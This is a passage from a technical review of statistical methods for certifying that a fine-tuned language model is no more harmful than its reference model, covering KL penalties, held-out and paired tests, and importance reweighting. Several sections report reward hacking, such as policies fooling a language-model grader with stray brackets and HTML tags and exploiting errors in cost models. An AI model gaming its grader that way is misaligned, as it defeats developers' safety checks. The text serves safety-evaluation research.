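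That average includes some increases. On the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, the measured rate rose for four of the six models and fell for two, both trained from a mathematics model that responded harmfully 63% of the time. The clearest rise, from 9.9% to 15.7%, was in the model trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the safest starting model. For a developer who has promised "no worse than the reference model", that result matters more than the average over all six.

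The KL penalty probably contributed little to the good results. Cho and colleagues list a penalty weight of 0.001 for the 32B model. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy at that weight would multiply the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^1000. Something other than the penalty therefore kept the trained model closer to the reference than that.

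Researchers in safe reinforcement learning explicitly account for whether a change to a policy raises or lowers its cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a bound behind a method called constrained policy optimization. The new policy's cost is at most the old policy's cost, plus an estimate of the change, plus an error term that grows with the distance between the policies. Only the estimated change can be negative, so only it can establish an improvement. The error term is needed because the new policy may reach states that the old one rarely visited. If the developer treats a whole response as one step, this term vanishes, leaving the average cost difference on the new policy's own responses.

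### When the learned score is wrong

A KL penalty is usually meant to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. The policy can exploit errors in a learned cost model in the same way.

The newest experiments show that a KL penalty helps but isn't always the best remedy. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with another language model as the grader. Without a penalty, models learned to fool the grader with stray brackets and HTML tags, and the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5% instead. It reached 67.8% with gradient regularization, which steers training away from solutions where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply. When a program checked the answers, a smaller model reached 44% with the KL penalty and 52% without it.

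Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the reference model with the current model at regular intervals. This gave better summaries than a fixed reference in three of four comparisons. In theory, the optimum after i rounds is the same as under a single penalty with coefficient β/i toward the original model. Resetting the reference may make sense for quality, but it weakens any link between the trained model's harm rate and the original model's, as it does in the later rounds of Safe RLHF.

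The formula for the ideal policy shows why a penalty can't correct a mistaken score. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, considers two outputs that the reference model finds equally likely. If the score wrongly ranks the worse output higher, the ideal policy will produce it more often at every β, though a heavier penalty reduces the difference. If its score is 1 point higher, the odds in its favor are about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 1.1 to 1 at β = 10.

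*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had earlier identified a more extreme failure. It proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies have an arbitrarily high reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, these policies may be no more useful than the reference model. To illustrate, suppose the reference model gives a response with a mistaken reward of one million once in a trillion tries. A candidate that gives it once in 100,000 tries gains 10 points of average reward at a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats.

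If true harm has a heavy tail, with rare responses that are catastrophic, no KL limit above zero bounds the average harm. Pinsker's bound still holds if each response is scored only as harmful or harmless, but only because this scoring counts a catastrophe the same as an insult.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this failure in the reward models they tested. Scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the Starling reward model scored unusually highly. If 1% of responses had used the best example they found, the KL divergence would have been about 13 nats and the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03 points. They proved that relaxing the penalty does lead to better responses when errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, but they thought independence unlikely in practice.

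They also doubted that a hard cap on the divergence would be safer than a penalty. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Under such a cap, a policy that has learned to exploit the reward may gain more by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses. This argument was based on a toy model, not an experiment.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raised a separate worry about the reference model. This model often predicts what trusted people would write, and a cautious predictor leaves some probability for behavior those people would never choose. A policy can therefore stay close to the predictor while behaving very differently from the people. Cohen and colleagues proved that a KL constraint toward such a predictor becomes unreliable for a sufficiently capable agent. Their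 experiment with a language model suggested that the problem could matter in practice, although the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the full failure.

### What closeness protects

The best argument for the penalty is that it keeps other evidence about harm usable. Developers usually train a cost model on responses from the reference model or a similar one. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that, for reward models, the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses the reward model was trained on. If the candidate starts writing in a style absent from the cost model's training data, low cost scores may be very weak evidence that its responses are harmless.

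Closeness also determines how much the cost model's errors matter in the theorem of Huang and colleagues on missed margins. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the cost model's comparison of two reference responses to the same prompt. If the ideal policy meets the margin according to the cost model, then its true expected cost exceeds the permitted level by at most

ε · (1 + √(E_ref[w²])) / √2,

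where w is the importance weight. If the candidate equals the reference model, w is always 1 and the allowance is 1.4ε. If the average of w² is 9, the allowance doubles to 2.8ε. The cost model supplies the direction, and closeness limits how far its errors can grow.

But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that this allowance is small. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million tries and the candidate gives it once in 100. The divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but the importance weight of that response is 10,000, so the average of w² is about 101 and the allowance is 7.8ε. The cost model was probably never trained on this response, so its score could be badly wrong. Limiting the importance weights themselves would rule out such a candidate. Prinster and colleagues note that it would also limit the KL divergence.

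## Testing the finished model on held-out prompts

A developer can test a finished model by having it answer prompts not used in its training, scoring the answers for harm, and calculating how high the model's true average harm score could plausibly be. HC-RLHF, a method by Chittepu and colleagues, includes such a test in fine-tuning. The published version compares the model's harm score with a fixed threshold, but a small change lets it compare the model with the reference model instead.

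### How HC-RLHF trains and tests

Like other Seldonian algorithms, HC-RLHF trains a candidate on one part of its data and tests it on the rest. In the largest experiment, it trained on 72,000 prompts and tested on 4,000. Training uses a stricter cost limit than the test. The algorithm then freezes the candidate and uses it to generate a new response to every test prompt. The cost model scores these responses, and the algorithm uses the scores to compute an upper confidence bound U on the candidate's expected cost. It returns the candidate if U is at most the threshold τ, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

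The bound comes from Student's t-test. If n responses have an average cost c̄ and a standard deviation s, then

U = c̄ + t · s / √n,

where t is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and 1.645 for δ = 0.05 when n is large. Suppose the average is −0.3, the standard deviation is 5, and δ is 0.1. With 4,000 prompts, U is about −0.2 and the candidate passes at τ = 0. With 100 prompts, U is about +0.34 and the same candidate fails.

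Training uses a stricter limit than the test, c̄ + K·s ≤ τ, because a candidate trained to sit exactly at the threshold would usually fail. K is the sum of 4t/√B, which allows for noise in a training batch of size B, and 2t/√n, which allows for noise in the later test. Four graphics processors each handled 32 responses at a time. If B counts all 128, K is about 0.5, so the training target is an average cost about half a standard deviation below τ. The test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

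As a side effect, the stricter limit can penalize responses for being too safe, because both unusually harmless and unusually harmful responses increase the standard deviation. With K = 0.5, the training penalty is lowest for a response two standard deviations safer than average and rises for anything safer.

### Why a bad model rarely gets through

HC-RLHF releases a model that violates the constraint only if the candidate's true expected cost is above the limit τ while the upper bound U is at or below τ, which means U is lower than the cost it is meant to bound. For any model fixed before the test, this happens with probability at most δ. The probability is at most δ for every candidate that training might produce, so it is also at most δ for the whole procedure.

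The argument holds however the candidate was trained, even if training was badly tuned or full of bugs. But the developer must have fixed both the candidate and the cost model without looking at the test prompts. The test prompts must also be independent draws from the distribution of prompts that users will send, and that distribution must not change after release.

The t-test also assumes that the sample's average cost is normally distributed. This is approximately true in large samples, unless a few rare responses dominate the average. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution but requires a known range for the costs. A neural network's scores have no guaranteed range, so a developer would have to clip them, and the certificate would then cover the clipped scores. If costs are clipped to between −20 and 20 in the example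 above, Hoeffding's bound adds 0.68 to the average instead of 0.10, and the candidate fails even with 4,000 prompts.

### What the experiments tested

The main check of the guarantee was 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, at τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. No trial released a model that violated the constraint. This result only suggests that the true failure rate is below about 10%, since a rate of 10% would still produce no failures in 30 independent trials about 4% of the time. The trials were also not fully independent, because they resampled their training data from a common pool.

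A bigger weakness is that every candidate passed. The trials show that the training method can produce models well within the limit, but they don't show whether the test would reject a bad one. To find out, researchers would have to test models that slightly exceed the limit and count how many pass.

Another experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, tried the thresholds 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with a single trial at each. HC-RLHF's model met all five, while Safe RLHF's model missed the limit at −9 and −12. That is about what one would expect when one method aims at the limit and the other aims below it, and Safe RLHF with a stricter target might have done as well. (The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero and never subtracts τ. This is presumably a slip, because it gives the right test only when τ = 0.)

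In all these trials, the same cost model guided training and checked the result, so the test could not reveal harm that this cost model misses. Some independent evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, which compared responses to 100 test prompts. It rated the Llama version of HC-RLHF less harmful than the starting model in 85 cases and more harmful in 7. It rated the same version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

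### Testing against the reference model

To test the relative constraint, the developer has both models answer every test prompt and subtracts one cost from the other:

D = c(x, y) − c(x, y_ref).

This is the paired difference. The candidate passes if

D̄ + t · s_D / √n ≤ m,

where D̄ and s_D are the average and standard deviation of the differences, and m is the margin. The proof is the same as before, and arbitrary shifts in the cost model's scores between prompts cancel.

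*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a release procedure of this kind, which keeps the old model whenever the new one fails. The paper tests the procedure on simulated scores and small networks that recognize handwritten digits, not on language models.

The developer could also test the two models on separate sets of prompts, but pairing them is more precise. Some prompts tempt both models and others tempt neither, and in a paired test this shared variation drops out. In Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the variance of a difference is given as

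Var(D) = Var(c) + Var(c_ref) − 2 · Cov(c, c_ref),

where c and c_ref are the two models' costs on the same prompt. Suppose each model responds harmfully to 10% of prompts: both do so on 7%, only the candidate on 3% and only the reference model on another 3%. Counting a harmful response as 1 and any other as 0, the variance is 0.18 with separate prompts but 0.06 with shared ones. Pairing therefore cuts the number of prompts per model to a third.

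Pairing can further reduce the number of human labels needed. Balachandran (*Pay Only for Disagreement*, 2026) notes that when two classifiers give the same output, they are equally right or wrong, so only their disagreements need labels. In Balachandran's experiments, among updates that needed any labels, this cut the median number from 2,906 to 327. The method doesn't carry over directly to open-ended replies, which almost always differ in wording, and Balachandran excludes them from the paper's guarantee.

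### Several responses to one prompt

Sampling K responses per prompt from each model makes the differences less noisy. The developer averages the costs within each prompt and then applies the test to the n differences between averages. Their variance is

ω² + (σ² + σ_ref²) / K,

where ω² is the variance between prompts in the true difference, and σ² and σ_ref² are the average variances of a single response from each model.

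How much extra responses per prompt help depends on why the two models' responses differ. Suppose both models respond harmfully half the time to each of the same 12% of prompts, and never to the rest. With one response per prompt, their responses differ on 6% of prompts by chance, and sampling four responses per prompt cuts the variance of the estimated difference between the models to a quarter. But if each model always responds to a given prompt in the same way, and the two differ on 6% of prompts, extra responses don't reduce the variance.

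In tests of ability, chance often seems to account for much of the variance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) examined HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical pairs of models, pairing reduced the standard error of the difference from 6 percentage points to 4, and averaging over many answers reduced it further, to 1 or 2. Refusals may behave differently, so a developer should first estimate the variances on development prompts.

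Pooling all the responses as if they were independent is a serious error. If each model always behaves the same way on a given prompt, ten responses to that prompt contain no more information than one, but the pooled standard error is about a third of the true standard error. A candidate that should pass 5% of the time would then pass 30%.

Related prompts cause the same problem. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used six paraphrases of most test questions and treated each group of six as a single unit. A developer who draws several prompts from the same user's conversations should likewise group them by user.

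Kaplan also compared two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For questions about self-interested behavior, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, as expected by chance. But the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, more than many margins. The developer should therefore run both models on the same server at the same time.

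### Why "no significant increase" is not enough

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice and tested it on 35 clearly harmful requests. The share it refused fell from 87.1% to 78.6%, but this was within the noise, because 35 requests are too few to reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points. A developer could therefore truthfully report no significant increase in harm, even though the model complied with 8.5 points more of the requests.

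The same problem can arise in larger tests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, switched on the reasoning mode of four Qwen3 models and measured how often their answers were unsafe. Paired tests found significant increases in the three smaller models but not in the largest, whose rate rose from 18.3% to 20.0%. That rise would still be too large for a developer who had promised an increase of at most one percentage point.

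In a significance test of this kind, the candidate is presumed to be no worse unless the data show harm, whereas for a certificate it is presumed to exceed the margin unless the data show otherwise. The table gives the approximate chance of release under each rule when the models disagree on 6% of prompts and both rules use a 5% error rate.

| True change in harm rate | Certificate, margin of 1 point, 5,100 prompts | Certificate, margin of 0, 5,100 prompts | "No significant increase", 5,100 prompts | "No significant increase", 500 prompts |
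|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 point | over 99% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| +0.5 points | 43% | 0.1% | 57% | 88% |
| +1 point | 5% | under 0.1% | 10% | 77% |
| +2 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 43% |

With 500 prompts, a candidate with 2 extra points of harm passes the significance rule 43% of the time. A developer can make that rule easier to pass by collecting less data, but doing so makes a certificate harder to get.

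Zhang and colleagues simulated candidate models that were just over the permitted loss in one of 32 categories, with 512 examples in each. A rule that released any model with no detected harm let them through in 99.7% of trials, while a certificate with δ = 0.05 let them through in 2.6%. With only one category, the rates were 92.7% and 2.9%. Adding categories weakened the harm detector because it divided its error rate among them, so it needed stronger evidence to detect harm in any one category.

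Non-inferiority trials in medicine use the same logic as the certificate. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* requires the whole confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of the margin, using a one-sided 97.5% interval, which corresponds to δ = 0.025. The margin needs both a clinical and a statistical justification. The agency drafted a replacement in 2025, the *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*. For a language model, a comparable standard would mean choosing the margin before seeing any results, and because the extra harm is tolerable rather than because the available prompts are enough to test it.

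With a margin of zero, a candidate as harmful as the reference model has only about a 5% chance of passing an exact test at δ = 0.05, however many prompts there are. Suppose the models disagree on 300 test prompts. If they are equally harmful, the candidate is the worse one on about 150 of these, give or take 9. To pass, it can be the worse one on at most 135. With 5,100 prompts, a candidate needs to be about 1 percentage point safer than the reference model to have a 90% chance of passing.

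### How many prompts a test needs

The number of prompts for a t-test is approximately

n = (z_δ + z_power)² · Var(D) / (m − Δ)²,

where Δ is the true change in harm. For δ = 0.05, z_δ is 1.645, and for a 90% chance of passing, z_power is 1.28. If the models disagree on 6% of prompts and are equally harmful overall, Var(D) is 0.06. A margin of 1 percentage point then needs

2.93² · 0.06 / 0.01² ≈ 5,100 prompts.

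The medical standard of δ = 0.025 raises the number of prompts required to about 6,300. Halving the margin instead quadruples the original number, to about 20,600. The test also requires about 20,600 prompts if the candidate really is half a point more harmful than the reference model, because only half the margin is left. Testing a more lightly tuned model, which disagrees with the reference model on 3% of prompts, takes about 2,600.

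This calculation is easy to get wrong. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that a common shortcut, adjusting a formula for separate samples to account for correlation, is off by about a factor of two when the models are close. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can simulate the test instead.

These numbers rely on the normal approximation, which fails when disagreements are rare. Suppose the margin is half a percentage point, and a candidate gives new harmful responses to 1% of prompts but otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model. A test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of producing none of the new harmful responses. Every difference is then zero, so the standard deviation and the upper bound are also zero, and the candidate passes. This happens about seven times as often as δ = 0.05 allows. With 5,100 prompts and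 about 300 disagreements, the approximation is good.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem but gives a much wider bound. A paired difference between two yes-or-no scores ranges from −1 to 1, and the inequality allows for the worst distribution in that range. An empirical Bernstein bound is a compromise that uses the observed variance as well as the range. The table compares them for δ = 0.05 and a 6% disagreement rate. The half-width is the amount the bound adds to the observed average.

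| Bound | Prompts for a half-width of 1 point | Prompts for an equally harmful candidate to have a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 1,600 | 5,100 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 7,500 | 12,800 |
| Hoeffding | 60,000 | 76,000 |

Scoring 76,000 pairs of responses is cheap with a cost model but expensive with human raters, and either way the developer needs 76,000 independent prompts. In their digit experiments, Zhang and colleagues used Hoeffding's bound with 35 to 37 test images per digit and a permitted loss of 3 percentage points. The bound's half-width was about 41 points, so no realistic candidate could have passed, and all ten failed. The t-test with a few hundred observed disagreements seems reasonable for most developers, provided they say that its δ is approximate.

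Testing for several kinds of harm at once also takes more data, because a good candidate has more chances to fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of 14 independent tests, it has only a 23% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 90% would take about 10,000 prompts per category instead of 5,100. Each test can still use the full δ if the developer releases a candidate only when it passes every test. A candidate that violates a constraint would have to pass the test for that constraint, which happens with probability at most δ, so the stricter δ/d that Satija and colleagues used for d objectives is unnecessary for this decision.

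### Trying many checkpoints on the same prompts

Training produces many checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. If a developer tested them all and released whichever passed, some bad ones would pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly over the limit, and found that releasing any that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Their candidates had independent errors, whereas checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so testing many checkpoints probably raises the risk of a harmful release by less than the simulation suggests.

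The simplest remedy is again to choose one checkpoint using separate development prompts, however many comparisons that takes, and test only that one.

A developer who wants to test J checkpoints can apply the Bonferroni correction by testing each one at an error rate of δ/J instead of δ. In the simulation, this reduced harmful releases to 3.0%. In the earlier example, the number of prompts needed rises only from 5,100 to about 8,900 for 10 checkpoints and 12,500 for 100.

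The developer can also fix an order in advance and test each checkpoint at the full δ, stopping at the first failure. A violating model can pass only if the earliest violating model in the order also passes, which has probability at most δ. The developer could start with the checkpoint that looked safest in development, work towards the more helpful ones, and release the most helpful one that passed. This bound holds even if the order is badly chosen, but an early failure can end the search before it reaches a good model.

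Often, a candidate fails and the developer trains another. A Bonferroni correction still works if the developer fixed the number of attempts in advance and learns only that each candidate failed. Each new candidate then depends only on the training data and the fact that all earlier ones failed, so the sequence of candidates up to the first pass is the same whatever the test prompts contain. Once someone reads the failed responses or trains on the test prompts, the next candidate can depend on those prompts, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

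Even with new prompts for each attempt, a developer who keeps trying until something passes raises the chance of a false pass. Ten attempts at δ = 0.05, each with a candidate exactly at the limit, have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. Balachandran suggests giving attempt k a share of the total error rate proportional to 1/k², which allows unlimited attempts. For a total of 0.05, the first attempt gets about 0.03 and needs 6,000 prompts in the running example, while the tenth gets 0.0003 and needs about 13,300.

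Checking results as they come in and stopping as soon as the candidate passes is a hidden form of repeated testing. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, recommend bounds that remain valid however often anyone looks. They used such bounds to put an upper limit on the share of decisions that an update changes outside its intended subject. On multiple-choice questions, they certified limits of 5% with a few hundred to a few thousand samples. They could not certify any update on open-ended chat, where regrouping the prompts into different batches was alone enough to change the substance of 11% to 21% of the unmodified model's responses. This problem should affect a harm test less, since it counts only changes that affect how harmful a response is.

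## Certifying a new model from the reference model's recorded responses

The held-out test needs someone to score the candidate's own responses for harm, which isn't always possible. Expert labels are expensive, and Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) point out in *OTROPE* that a company's existing labels are usually for an older model's responses. Sometimes it isn't safe to let the candidate act, for example if it issues refunds or controls machinery. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) consider a learned controller that might replace the existing one in a chemical plant. They would hand over control only if the old controller's records show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the new one is better.

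### Reweighting the records

To infer the candidate's harm from the reference model's responses, the developer counts each recorded response more heavily if the candidate would give it more often. If p(x) is the probability of prompt x, then

E_π[c] = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) · c(x, y)

= Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) · c(x, y)

= E_ref[w · c],

where w is the importance weight. The second line only multiplies and divides by π_ref(y|x), so the identity is exact as long as the reference model could have given every response that the candidate can give.

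In the earlier example with three responses, tuning for reward alone raised the probability of the harmful response from 10% to 32%, so its weight is about 3.2. If 100 of 1,000 recorded responses are harmful, the weighted estimate is 100 · 3.2 / 1,000, or 32%, and nobody has labeled anything the candidate wrote. Subtracting the reference model's cost gives

E_π[c] − E_ref[c] = E_ref[(w − 1) · c],

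so (w − 1) · c can take the place of the paired difference in a test of the relative constraint.

### How quickly the records lose their value

When a few responses have very large weights, they dominate the average. The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which for n records is roughly n / E_ref[w²]. In the example, E_ref[w²] is 1.65, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 610.

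The KL divergence sets a minimum for this loss. Applying the identity with w in place of c gives

E_ref[w²] = E_π[w] = E_π[e^(ln w)] ≥ e^(E_π[ln w]) = e^KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The inequality is Jensen's: the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average.

| KL divergence | The effective sample shrinks at least | 5,100 records are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 2.7-fold | 1,900 |
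| 5 nats | 148-fold | 34 |
| 10 nats | 22,000-fold | less than one |

The loss can be far greater, since *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that E_ref[w²] can be infinite even when the divergence is finite. But a large E_ref[w²] tends to overstate how many records are needed. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that about e^KL records are necessary and sufficient when ln w stays fairly close to its average.

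Their theorem for rare events implies that estimating a rare harm takes more records, about (1/p) · e^D, where p is the reference model's harm rate and D is the divergence between the two models' harmful responses. With p = 2% and D = 5 nats, even a rough estimate takes 50 · 148, or about 7,400 records.

Long responses make this much worse because the weight is a product over tokens. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on language-model training, notes that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with length. If each token adds 0.02 nats, a 250-token response reaches 5 nats and a 500-token response reaches 10.

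With too few records, the estimate of the candidate's harm is usually too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the average weight, which should be 1, is then likely to come out well below 1. The records are missing heavily weighted responses, so the estimate leaves out any harm in them. Suppose the candidate gives a certain harmful response once in 100 tries and the reference model gives it once in a million. A sample of 5,100 records has a 99.5% chance of not containing it. The estimate then misses one percentage point of harm, but the average weight is about 0.99, which looks normal. The sample variance doesn't reveal the problem either, so the candidate can easily pass a t-test on these records.

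### Attempts with real models

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They scored the quality of responses rather than harm, and treated GPT-5's judgments as correct. The effective sample size was below 1% of the records. Even for a copy of the model that had produced the records, it was 26% when it should have been 100%, because the probabilities they obtained for the recorded texts were unreliable. A developer who runs both models on the same software should get more reliable probabilities.

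Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the reweighted estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. Estimates from fresh responses ranked them correctly 94% of the time. For models that really differed, only 19% to 49% of the recorded responses resembled what the new model would typically write, and smoothing can't supply the missing responses.

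Reweighting can also miss a real improvement. Radi and colleagues trained controllers for Mountain Car and tested each on 280 recorded trajectories at a time. Two of their three training methods produced policies better than the one that generated the recordings. The test based on importance weights alone never detected the improvement, but tests that also used a fitted model of the environment did.

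Xiang and colleagues weight old labeled responses by how close they are in meaning to unlabeled responses sampled from the new model, rather than by the probabilities of exact texts. They use these weights to correct the scores of a language-model judge. On four comparisons of how often people preferred a model's responses, the average error was 1 to 10 percentage points, compared with 26 to 41 for importance weighting. The importance weights had to be estimated because the models' probabilities were unavailable. An error of several points is too large for a margin of one point, and the theory guarantees only that the error shrinks as data accumulate. The theory also assumes that responses with similar meanings have similar judging errors, which may fail for replies that differ only in a drug dose.

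### Capping the policy instead of the estimate

A common remedy for huge weights is to clip them, for example by counting every weight above 10 as 10. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that this reduces the variance but biases the estimate. Clipping can only lower the estimated harm, so the bias again makes the new model look safer than it is.

Prinster and colleagues clip the policy itself. In conformal policy control, the developer releases a model whose importance weights really are limited, so the weighted estimate describes the released model without this bias. The capped policy is

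π_β(y|x) = min(π(y|x), β · π_ref(y|x)) / ψ(x),

where β is the cap and ψ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A very low cap gives back the reference model, and a very high one gives the candidate. In the three-response example:

| Cap β | Refuses | Helps safely | Helps harmfully | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (reference model) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 43% | 11% | 1.08 |
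| 1 | 30% | 56% | 14% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 24% | 53% | 23% | 2.27 |
| Very high (candidate) | 21% | 47% | 32% | 3.18 |

To choose the cap, Prinster and colleagues extend conformal risk control, which picks a setting, such as a confidence threshold, so that the expected loss is at most a chosen level α. The method adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss, B, to the labeled cases, then picks the least cautious setting that keeps the average loss at or below α. With 999 labeled cases, B = 1 and α = 2%, the recorded losses may add up to at most 19, because the imaginary case accounts for 1 of the 20 allowed.

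The original proof requires that a more cautious setting never increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that this condition keeps the method stable when one case is left out of the data, and that this stability controls the expected loss. A policy cap may not satisfy the condition. For instance, if the candidate is safer than the reference model, a lower cap increases harm. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, found that without the condition the expected loss can exceed α by an amount on the order of √(ln m / n) when the method chooses among m settings using n cases. For 100 settings and 5,100 cases, that is about 3 percentage points, up to a constant factor.

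Conformal policy control works as follows when all the records come from one reference model:

1. The developer starts with a reference model whose expected loss is at most α, collects labeled responses from it, and sets some aside for calibration.
2. The developer trains a candidate by any method, without using the calibration records.
3. The program lists possible caps in increasing order. For each cap it computes the weight wᵢ = π_β(yᵢ|xᵢ) / π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ) of every calibration record and the largest weight, w_max, that a new response could have.
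4. It checks whether (Σ wᵢ·cᵢ + w_max·B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α. It stops at the first cap that fails and keeps the one before it.
5. In use, the candidate writes a response, and the program accepts it with probability min(1, β·π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)). After a rejection the candidate writes another. The accepted responses follow π_β exactly.

Suppose α is 15% and 100 of 1,000 calibration responses are harmful. At β = 1, the estimate in step 4 is (140 + 1.4) / 1,001.4, or 14.1%, so the cap passes. At β = 2, the estimate is 22.8%, so the program keeps β = 1. The candidate then writes an average of 1.4 responses for each one a user sees.

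Starting with the cautious caps is essential to the proof. The guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record is replaced. If α is 2%, B is 1 and the cap typically changes by 1%, the bound is about 3%. The theorem doesn't say how large ε is for a given model.

### What the experiments regulated

The medical experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to several thousand health questions from four collections. GPT-4o had split each answer into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. The program removed claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A higher threshold can increase this loss. For example, if one of an answer's ten claims is false, removing five true claims raises the loss from 10% to 20%.

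Prinster and colleagues chose the threshold on 70% of the questions and tested it on the rest, across 20 levels of α from 0.5% to 10% and 25 random splits. The average false share was at or below α at every level. Their method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative, Learn Then Test, has a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, which requires more caution. The experiment filtered finished answers without changing the distribution from which GPT-3.5-Turbo drew them, so it tested the extension of conformal risk control but not the capping of a policy.

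Another experiment did regulate a language model, Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. The model proposed 32-token sequences in an artificial version of protein design, and a program checked whether each one was valid. The model went through 20 rounds of DPO. Without a cap, more than 80% of its sequences soon became invalid. A cap let the developers control the invalid share through α. When α was above 0.6, the best designs were slightly better than without a cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

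This shows that the mechanism can work on a tiny language model. But a level of 0.6 allows 60% of outputs to fail, whereas a developer of a chat model may want to hold harm near 2%. The outputs were also much shorter than most chat replies, and the program approximated the weights because the records came from several rounds of models. A third experiment, with α = 0.2, used no language model; the cap controlled which records a statistical model selected for training.

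### An average is not a certificate

Conformal policy control keeps the expected loss at or below a limit α, where the expectation averages over possible calibration samples as well as prompts. Suppose α is 2% and the procedure releases a model with 1% harm nine times in ten and a model with 11% harm one time in ten. The average is 2%, so the guarantee holds. A certificate for a 2% limit with δ = 0.05 would not allow this, because the released model exceeds the limit 10% of the time, more than the 5% that δ permits.

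Conversely, a procedure that releases a model with 2% harm 95% of the time and a completely harmful one 5% of the time meets the certificate, but its expected harm is 6.9%. Prinster and colleagues therefore say that neither guarantee is always stronger than the other.

A developer can use Markov's inequality to turn an expected-loss guarantee into a certificate, because the probability that the harm rate exceeds k times its expected value is at most 1/k. For a 2% limit and δ = 0.05, the expected harm must be at most 0.1%, so the reference model would already have to be that safe.

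An advantage of conformal policy control over a simple test is that a cap can make an overly harmful candidate safe enough to use. But the cap applies to good and bad changes alike. In the three-response example, the policy with β = 1 has 14% harm and an expected reward of 0.84, while training with λ = 1.2 gave 12% harm and slightly more reward.

### Setting the level to an unknown harm rate

To promise that a model is no worse than the reference model, the developer has to choose α based on the reference model's harm rate, p, which is unknown. The method assumes that p is at most α, and to promise at most m extra harm, the developer also needs α to be at most p + m. If m is zero, α would have to equal p exactly.

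Setting α to the reference model's observed harm rate doesn't work. If 20 of 1,000 calibration responses are harmful and α is 2%, even the reference model fails the check, because the imaginary harmful response raises its estimate to 21 / 1,001, or 2.1%. No cap passes, so the developer keeps the reference model, which is safe but makes the fine-tuning pointless. This also violates the theorem's assumption that some cap passes.

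A positive margin m makes the problem manageable because the developer can estimate p on separate records and set α slightly above the estimate. If p is about 2% and m is 1 percentage point, setting α half a point above an estimate from about 3,000 labeled responses places it between p and p + m with 95% confidence.

A different loss removes the unknown rate altogether. Suppose the records contain two independent reference responses, y and y′, to each prompt, and cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The developer can treat y′ as part of the prompt and define the loss as

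(c(x, y) − c(x, y′) + 1) / 2.

Both responses come from the same model, so that model's expected loss is exactly 0.5 for any p. Setting α to 0.5 + m/2 limits the expected extra harm to m plus the error from ε. If the margin m is zero, α equals the model's expected loss, so the search still cannot start.

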